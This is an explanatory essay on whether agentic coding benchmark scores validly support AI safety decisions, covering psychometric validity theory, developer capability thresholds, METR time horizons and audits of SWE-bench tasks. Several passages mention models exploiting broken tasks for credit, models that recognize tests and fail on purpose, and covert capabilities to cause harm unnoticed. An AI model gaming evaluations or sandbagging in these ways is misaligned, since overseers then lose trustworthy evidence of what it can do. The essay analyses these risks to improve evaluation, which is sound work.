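# Construct validity of agentic coding evaluations used in safety decisions

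## Coding agents, their tests and the idea of construct validity

In an agentic coding evaluation, an AI model works over many steps in a computer environment to write or repair software. A program, a rubric or a judge then grades the result. AI developers and outside evaluators publish the scores as measures of programming skill. They also use them to help judge whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, so it is important to know what the scores measure. Since the 1950s, psychologists and educational researchers have argued over the same question about tests of people, under the name of construct validity.

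For example, a user of a calendar library might report that events repeating on the last day of the month vanish in February. The model receives the report and a copy of the library's code repository (the folder that holds its source files) from before anyone fixed the fault. A language model only produces text, so other software runs the commands it writes, returns the output, and ends the attempt after a set time or number of steps. The model searches the code, reproduces the fault, edits two files and stops. The evaluator then runs tests that the model never saw. Some check that the February events now appear, and others check that functions which worked before still work. If all the tests pass, the attempt counts as a success.

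The task consists of the bug report, the repository and the criteria for success. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits, and the model and harness together form the agent. The grader is the set of hidden tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a single attempt a "trial" and its complete record, including the tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, a "transcript". It runs several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successes. If an agent attempts 500 tasks once each and passes 300, its pass rate is 60 percent.

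That 60 percent describes the results of 500 attempts. Readers usually want it to represent something broader, such as the ability to repair unfamiliar software without help, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such an assumed attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct, for a stated use.

### Validation as a test of predictions

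The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked between 1950 and 1954 on what test publishers should investigate before they release a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea fully in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) and distinguished it from simpler kinds of validation. An employer who only wants to predict job performance can correlate test scores with later performance. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the words on a list can test them on a sample of those words. Construct validation becomes necessary when investigators accept neither an outcome nor a set of items as a full definition of the quality they care about, as is the case with general skill at software work.

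They proposed stating a theory of the construct as a web of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network, and then checking the predictions. In their invented example, a test X has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) X can be used to predict sweating without any claim about what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures, for instance, academic ambition. More results can help settle the question. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible. This pattern is consistent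 with a theory of anxiety but hard to explain with a theory of ambition.

Likewise, if the pass rate on the repair tasks measures skill at repairing unfamiliar software, a model with a high score should also do well on repositories that appeared after its training ended, and rewording the bug reports should make little difference to its score. A model that only remembers published fixes would do well on the old repositories and badly on the new ones.

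Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor check. A failed prediction alone does not show which of these is the cause. A test developer may reasonably bet on any of them and keep working. Cronbach and Meehl held the test's users to a stricter rule. The burden of proof is on the test, and nobody has grounds to base a final decision on it until there is evidence that it measures the construct.

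They also gave outside outcomes no special authority. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They later trusted it over touch because its readings were more regular and a theory of heat explained them. Similarly, an evaluator might compare coding scores with maintainers' decisions to accept or refuse a patch. Maintainers refuse patches for many reasons, including style and timing, so a disagreement may cast doubt on their decisions as well as on the test.

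A single figure for construct validity would be the share of the differences in scores that the construct accounts for, but Cronbach and Meehl thought that investigators could rarely do better than set bounds on that share. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of its reliable variance (the differences between people that are not noise) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then 0.60², or 36 percent, is a lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. This bound is tentative, because the test and the problem may overlap in something other than creativity. On these figures the share lies between 36 and 84 percent, and only further studies can narrow that range.

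### What validity belongs to

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Messick built on that idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, so a test can support one use but not another. A pass rate on bug repairs might be a sound basis for choosing between two coding assistants but a poor one for concluding that a model could not speed up AI research.

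Messick treated the older types of validity as parts of a single judgment, in which he distinguished six aspects:

- content: whether the tasks are relevant to the domain and represent it;
- substantive: whether test-takers actually use the mental processes that the tasks supposedly call for;
- structural: whether the way of scoring fits the structure of the skill;
- generalizability: whether the scores carry over to other tasks, groups and settings;
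- external: how the scores relate to other measures and to outcomes outside the test;
- consequential: what follows, intended or not, from using the scores.

Messick illustrates the structural aspect of validity, which is easy to overlook, with an algebra placement test whose single total score lets strength in some skills make up for weakness in others. An average pass rate does the same. If a harmful project needs several skills at once, the average may hide that a model lacks one of them. It may also hide that a model with a middling score is excellent at the one skill that matters.

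Three American professional associations in education and psychology jointly publish *Standards* for testing, whose definition of validity also ties the interpretation of scores to their proposed uses. In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) considers combining interpretation and use in one concept to be progress after a century of disagreement. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that supporting what a score means and supporting how people use it are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held back theory and practice. The dispute matters less for coding scores than it might seem, because a safety decision needs both evidence that a pass rate reflects skill at repair and separate evidence that such skill makes a model dangerous, whether or not both are called validity evidence.

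### Two threats to the meaning of a score

Construct underrepresentation is one of the two main ways a score can mislead in Messick's account. It means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. The repair tasks all begin with a written report of a definite fault and end when the tests pass. Working engineers also have to find out what a vague request means, choose between designs, and leave code that a colleague can follow a year later. An agent could pass nine tasks in ten without doing any of this. Long tasks make the problem harder, because the time each one takes limits how many an evaluator can run. Messick described the same conflict in performance tests of people, where an examiner seldom has time both to look closely at a few complex pieces of work and to cover the domain broadly.

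Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which can raise or lower them. If the evaluator has left a later release of the calendar library on the test machine, an agent can pass by copying the repaired function from it. That pass is no evidence that the agent could have found the fault. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness, and his example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. If the hidden tests call a new function by a name that the bug report never mentions, an agent that repairs the fault correctly but picks another name will fail. This is construct-irrelevant difficulty, which Messick illustrated with a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading.

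In schools, irrelevant difficulty is a worry mainly because it is unfair to the people it holds back. In a safety decision, the risk is that evaluators will conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill when only a fault in the test prevented it from succeeding. Irrelevant easiness tends to make them overestimate the model.

Whether a test should require a particular skill depends on how the evaluator has defined the construct. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge and yet belong to the broader construct of "mathematical power". Coding has many such cases. An evaluator who wants to measure the writing of correct code will regard a broken software installation as a flaw in the task. Another, who wants to know whether a model could work unattended for a day, has good reason to keep it in, since recovering from such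 trouble is part of the job. Unless the evaluators state their constructs, nobody can settle which of them is right about the task.

Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction the psychologist Harold Gulliksen made about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school, a test whose scores rise with it has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If it improves only test taking, the test has poor validity for that purpose. Training a model on thousands of bug-repair tasks is similar to coaching, and the resulting rise in its pass rate supports the test's validity as a measure of repair ability only if the model also gets better at unfamiliar repairs.

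### Reliability

A score is reliable if repeated trials, or different graders, give the same result. A reliable score can still be invalid, though the two properties are easy to confuse because both make a score look trustworthy. For example, a harness might cut off every command after 30 seconds when the calendar library's own tests take 50. The agent repairs the fault and runs those tests to check its work, but gets no result. It concludes that its repair caused a crash, and undoes it. If this happens in all ten trials, the score of zero out of ten is perfectly reliable but almost worthless as a measure of whether the model can repair the library, and a hundred more trials would produce the same score.

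Agreement among graders does not solve this problem. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that raters of an agent evaluation who all see the same distorted record can agree perfectly while reproducing its distortion. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, here consistency between tasks, may even lower validity, since it supports an interpretation of the scores only where the theory of the construct predicts it. Five hundred near-copies of the February task would give very consistent results but cover very little of software repair. Some reliability is still necessary, because a score that varies widely between runs can hardly support any conclusion.

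### From passes to a decision

The educational measurement scholar Michael Kane turned these ideas into a working method. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, a review of validity methods for health questionnaires, explains that the tester first states all the inferences that lead from observed scores to the decisions they will inform, and then evaluates how far evidence and theory support them. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing that covers simulated procedures and patients, sets out the usual steps. A trainee performs a procedure and a rater records a score. Several scores together stand for performance in the test setting, which in turn stands for performance in real life, and someone makes a decision on that basis. Any of these steps may be unjustified.

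A developer that cites a coding score in a safety decision relies on a similar chain of claims, with a judgment about danger added before the decision. This chain has five claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Observed passes: the agent did the intended work in the attempts that the grader passed, and failed to do it in the others. Audits of tasks and hidden tests bear on this, as do comparisons of the grader's verdicts with those of experts. So do transcripts. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, and Messick thought direct study of the process possibly the most illuminating evidence of all.

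2. Expected performance on such tasks: the pass rate would come out about the same on other tasks of the same kind. Here the primer lists the sampling strategy, the sample size and internal consistency as evidence. For 300 passes in 500 tasks the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 56 to 64 percent. The formula assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks independently from a defined population. Tasks that come in clusters from a few repositories do not satisfy it.

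3. Capability at real work: performance on the tasks reflects what the model could do in actual software projects. The evidence includes agreement with other measures of the same skill and separation from measures of different ones (convergent and discriminant validity), experiments that change the harness, and criterion evidence, which compares scores with outcomes outside the test such as code that a project accepts.

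4. A claim about danger: a model with this capability could, or could not, bring about some specified harm. This requires an account of which skills the harm calls for and how much of each, together with evidence from the kind of work in question. A coding score contains no such account.

5. A decision: given that claim, the safeguards in place are sufficient, or the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level at which the developer's safety framework requires stronger ones. The relevant evidence concerns the margin for error, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the cost of being wrong in either direction.

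Weaknesses at several stages of an evaluation can add up to a serious one. Caban gives the example of three successive stages that lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of the valid signal. If the losses are independent, 42 percent remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). He offers this product as a heuristic bound, not a proven one. Even one such percentage is hard to estimate for a test, so the calculation is more useful as a caution against judging each stage alone than as a way to compute validity.

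The chain also helps locate an error. With the 30-second limit, the grader's verdicts are correct, since the agent did hand in an unrepaired library. The agent would probably fail again on similar tasks under the same harness. The error is inferring from those failures that the model cannot do such repairs in real work, where an engineer could let the tests finish.

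## How coding scores enter safety decisions

The last two claims in the chain, about danger and about what to do, depend on what a developer treats as dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define this in advance in a published safety framework. All three include automating AI research among the capabilities that require stronger safeguards, because a model that sped up research could bring about other dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them. Coding scores matter most for this capability, since much of AI research consists of writing and running software.

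### What the thresholds name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a jump from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development.

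The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

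Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for automated research and development that a developer can cross in two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for" all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

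Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic also decided in July that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

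Substitution is something a particular model could do, but acceleration describes a whole company's output over years, so no single model's pass rate could establish it. In its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged, though with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. A day later, in an amended share prospectus, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. But the prospectus names no future models and gives no expected size for the acceleration, so an outsider cannot check the forecast.

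Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar levels for machine-learning research. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to the framework in April 2026. One covers stealth and situational awareness, which affect whether a model could hide what it is doing.

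The constructs in these texts are usefulness to a researcher, the ability to replace researchers, and the pace of progress. Software repair scores come closest to measuring the ability to replace researchers, but they cover only part of it. Researchers also choose which experiments to run and decide when to distrust a result, and fixing a reported bug to pass hidden tests doesn't require either skill.

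### From fixed tests to arguments

None of the three companies has made a particular pass rate its threshold, though Anthropic once came closer with an early placeholder test of autonomy, based on "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company stopped specifying evaluations in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In the same revision, it dropped a required sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be.

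The change makes validity harder to examine. With a fixed test, critics can spend years collecting evidence about whether its score supports a particular decision. When a developer builds a new argument for each model, the weight of a coding score may change from one report to the next. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its automated tests of autonomy had saturated, meaning that models passed too many of the tasks for the scores to be informative. According to the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the decision about Claude Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR did not think Anthropic had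 adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, from July 2025, commits the developers of the most capable models to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. Suitable evidence of it includes large enough samples, repeated runs, measures to keep test data out of training, and close inspection of some transcripts. External validity means that the results are a fair proxy for what the model does outside the test.

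These requirements correspond to the claims about observed passes and about capability at real work. A separate commitment to model how harm could come about covers the step from capability to danger. Signatories also agree to leave a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, including the possibility that an evaluation did not bring out everything a model can do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices align with the Code and with California's frontier AI law.

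### The time horizon

Decision-makers often use a summary figure rather than hundreds of separate task results. One of the best known is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on time-horizon estimates in judging Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR first estimates how long each task takes people with the relevant skills. Models then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

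p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human working time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the bracketed term by the same amount. When t equals h, that term is zero and p is one half.

Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so p = 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and p falls to 12 percent. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. Tasks with an 80 percent success rate take a person about an hour and a half, and those with a 99 percent rate take about ten minutes. With a gentler slope, b = 0.5, the horizon would still be four hours, but the 80 percent point would drop to 35 minutes.

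The formula uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty, so it predicts the same chance of success for a model on two tasks that each take an engineer six hours, even if one needs a single hard insight and the other needs sixty easy edits. The time also depends on how well the engineer knows the code. A maintainer who knows the calendar library might repair the February fault in twenty minutes, while an equally good engineer who had never seen the code might need three hours.

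The estimate is weakest when a model passes nearly everything. If the longest tasks in a collection take 16 hours and a model succeeds at 88 percent of them, a slope b of 1 puts its horizon two doublings further on, at 64 hours. A slope of 0.5 puts it four doublings further on, at 256 hours. No task in the collection is long enough to show which is right, so the answer depends on the slope that METR fits to shorter tasks and on a handful of failures. Counting exploits as successes can also change the estimate substantially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest capability evidence, and its full title ends with the words "and are getting harder to measure".

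### The capability index

A time horizon comes from one kind of task. To summarize results from many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI fits a capability index, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. This is difficult because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and 70 percent on one benchmark may represent more skill than 90 percent on another.

Epoch gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark k a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

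s = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A fitting procedure then estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the recorded scores. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different versions of an exam.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, each with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73 percent on the easier one and 27 percent on the harder one. Another model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50 percent would have a capability of 160, so the index would place it above the first model even though it was never tested on the easier benchmark. This comparison works only if enough models have been tested on both benchmarks to estimate the difference in difficulty.

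The formula uses only the difference between C and D, multiplied by a slope. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would therefore change no predicted score, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by giving two reference models fixed values. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 160 does not mean that a model is twice as capable as one at 80.

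Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies Epoch's method to benchmark results that Anthropic has assembled itself. The company can use the resulting number to track growth in "aggregate capabilities" from one model to the next. Because the benchmarks differ, a model's AECI score may not match its score on Epoch's index, and outsiders cannot repeat the fit where the underlying results are unpublished.

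Both versions reduce a model to one number, so they have the problem Messick saw in a single total score for algebra. If a model improves greatly at coding and stays the same at everything else, the index may rise only a little. This matters less the more closely the benchmark scores are correlated.

### Rankings, levels, trends and rule-outs

The same score can support different claims, and an error that is harmless for one may ruin another.

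Anthropic has to rank models by capability when it deploys a new one, because its policy calls for a fresh risk analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. Evaluation faults that affect both models equally matter little for this ranking. If hidden tests wrongly reject a tenth of each model's correct repairs, the better model still scores higher. A fault that lowers only the newer model's score is more dangerous because it can hide an improvement. For example, the old model might pass 70 percent of tasks and the new one might be able to pass 80, but lose 12 points to a time limit because it runs longer commands. The new model would then score 68, appear no more capable than the old one, and not receive a new analysis. Saturation has a similar effect, since two models that each pass 98 percent of the tasks look equally capable however much they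 differ on harder work.

Claims about level concern how much a model can do, for instance whether it is as useful as a mid-career engineer. A fault that affects every model equally cancels out when models are compared, but it still distorts claims about level. If 15 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible to pass, a model that scores 80 has passed 94 percent of the possible ones. If 12 of those 80 passes came from exploits on the possible tasks, the model did the intended work on 68 out of 85, or 80 percent. The score would then be right only because the two faults happened to offset each other, and the next model might exploit more tasks or fewer. For a safety threshold, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, but an overestimate can delay a useful model or lead a developer to entrust work to an agent that cannot do it.

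A measurement error distorts a trend much more when its size changes over time than when it stays constant. Suppose the true pass rate rises from 40 to 50 to 60 percent over three years, while exploits add nothing in the first year, 5 points in the second and 15 in the third. The recorded rates are then 40, 55 and 75 percent, so steady progress appears to accelerate. A benchmark nearing its ceiling has the opposite effect and can hide a real acceleration, which is the worse mistake under a threshold like Anthropic's.

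Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. If successive models, six months apart, have time horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, the logarithm of the horizon rises by the same amount each time, while the horizon in hours rises by more each time. Both scales rank the models in the same order. Shifting or stretching a capability index evenly does not change the ratio between two rates of growth, but replacing the logistic curve with another could, because it could stretch one part of the scale more than the rest.

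A threshold defined by a ratio is also sensitive to its baseline. If an index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, it has sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the true baseline was 9 points, the factor is 2.1, which would cross a threshold of 2. Real decisions can be this close. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private risk report of August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

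Ruling out a capability means claiming that the model cannot do something even with the best help from people who want it done. Most false passes don't weaken this claim, but false failures do, and so does treating a low success rate as inability. On the curve with a four-hour horizon, the model completes 12 percent of 16-hour tasks. Someone who could run ten independent attempts at such a task and recognize a good result would have a 72 percent chance of getting at least one. The 50 percent point is a sensible way to compare models, but it is far too high a threshold for ruling out what a determined user could get a model to do.

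### The rule-out argument in safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice to AI and distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer may argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe (an inability argument), that outside controls would stop it, that it could cause one but would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. An inability argument is attractive because it does not require knowing the model's motives.

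Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer describes the ways in which a model could contribute to serious harm, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the conditions for testing, and connects the results to the claim that the model lacks the capability. Reduced to its logic, the argument has three premises:

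1. Every realistic route to the harm requires the model to perform some task T.
2. Any model that could perform T could also pass the proxy tasks.
3. This model fails the proxy tasks, although the testers made a serious effort to help it succeed.

If all three premises are true, the model cannot perform T and so cannot cause the harm. The second premise requires the proxies to be no harder than the dangerous work. But evaluators who build a benchmark to separate the best models have reason to make its tasks as hard as they can, and hidden tests that reject correct repairs make the benchmark even harder to pass. A model could fail such a benchmark and still be able to cause the harm. The first premise can also be wrong, because a person working on a harmful project might do the step that the model finds hard.

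Failures are also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless there are many of them. Suppose a model attempted 38 independent proxy tasks once each and failed them all. At 95 percent confidence, its success rate could still be as high as 7.6 percent, and a model with that rate would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 before release, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that the tasks could not provide an upper bound. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made errors such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing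 poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR also considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, which a little additional information from Anthropic supported. Its final assessment therefore relied mainly on the trend, supplemented by observations of how the model worked.

OpenAI has reached the same limit in cybersecurity. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at its High threshold for cyber capabilities. Later test results and expert assessments led it to announce that it "cannot rule out" capabilities at the Critical level. The announcement does not establish that a model has those capabilities, but a rule-out argument supports a claim of safety only if the developer can show that the model lacks them.

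A safety argument can depend heavily on evidence about capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Further claims concern the models' alignment and the safeguards that would limit any damage. Anthropic's policy allows for this emphasis on capabilities. When a risk is merely plausible, the company expects the argument to be relatively simple and to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

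In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described the review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

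Because the conclusion depends so little on the other arguments, underestimating the models' capabilities would undermine it. Coding scores can supply only part of the evidence against such an underestimate, because they help show whether a model could write the software that sabotage requires but reveal little about whether it could do so unnoticed. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognizes a test could fail on purpose, and those failures would not be evidence of inability. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

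## Audits of tasks and graders

The first claim in the chain is that a pass means the agent did the intended work and a failure means it did not. An auditor can check this directly by reading a task's instructions, tests and reference solution, and sometimes the agents' attempts. Most published audits cover SWE-bench and its successors, whose tasks come from the history of real software projects.

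### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the changes that fixed them, and grades solutions using the tests that came with each fix. OpenAI found that many of the tasks were unfair. In 2024 it had experts review 1,699 of them, with three experts per task, and kept 500. AI developers then widely reported scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models.

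OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

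Auditors found serious faults in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its description covers only one of the bugs, although the tests check all three.

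OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4 percent of the full set of 500 is faulty. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models were already within three points of it. The audit would also have missed tasks with tests so weak that almost any attempt passes, because a model would not often fail them.

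Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. This is a sign of training-data contamination, meaning that a model's training text included the test problems, their solutions or closely related material.

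To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so a second judge model screened the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks were contaminated. Its evidence shows that contamination occurred, but not how many points it added to any score.

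Contamination distorts scores most where the tests are too strict. A model that remembers a function's name can pass a task that a better programmer who doesn't remember it would fail, so the task measures recall. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by slightly less than that in the preceding six months.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that requires longer code changes. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected a day after the recommendation. The writer had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and reported that many of the tests barely checked the required function. In one task, the tests enforced a bug by expecting the operator "is not one of"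 to return false for a value that was not in the list, so a correct solution would fail.

Within eight months the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of its own, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286 in parallel:

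- Investigator agents ran tests and searched the repositories, repeating each investigation several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
- Five trained software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view of it before they consulted the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

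OpenAI summarized the result as about 30 percent. Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74 percent of cases. The 445 tasks that passed the filter got no deeper review, so the audit may have missed faults among them. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so nobody can tell how often they would have called an unflagged task broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct work. Underspecified prompts lower them by omitting something the tests require. Misleading prompts usually lower scores because they point the model toward behavior the tests reject. Low-coverage tests raise scores by letting incomplete work pass. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the agents found in 4.1 percent of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4 percent. These tests are easy to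 overlook because an investigator has less reason to look into a pass than a failure.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models.

### Passes on broken tasks

The best score is 80.3 percent, or 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound, so a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 72.6 percent. At least 56 of the best model's passes, or 7.7 points, therefore came from tasks judged broken. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, which lowers the maximum to 65.9 percent and means that at least 105 passes, or 14.4 points, came from tasks judged broken.

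These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90 percent of them, it must also have passed more than half of the broken ones on either count. The minimums also assume that the 80.3 percent covers all 731 tasks. Evaluators sometimes drop tasks that do not run properly on their machines. For example, the results on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page cover 484 of the 500 tasks. If the scored tasks included fewer broken ones, the minimums would be smaller.

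Weak tests could explain some of the model's passes on broken tasks, since OpenAI counts tasks with weak tests as broken. Even if the model passed every task in that category, 3.6 points would remain on the agents' count (7.7 − 4.1) and 5.0 on the engineers' (14.4 − 9.4). Those passes would have to come from tasks with a different main fault, though some of those tasks may have had weak tests too.

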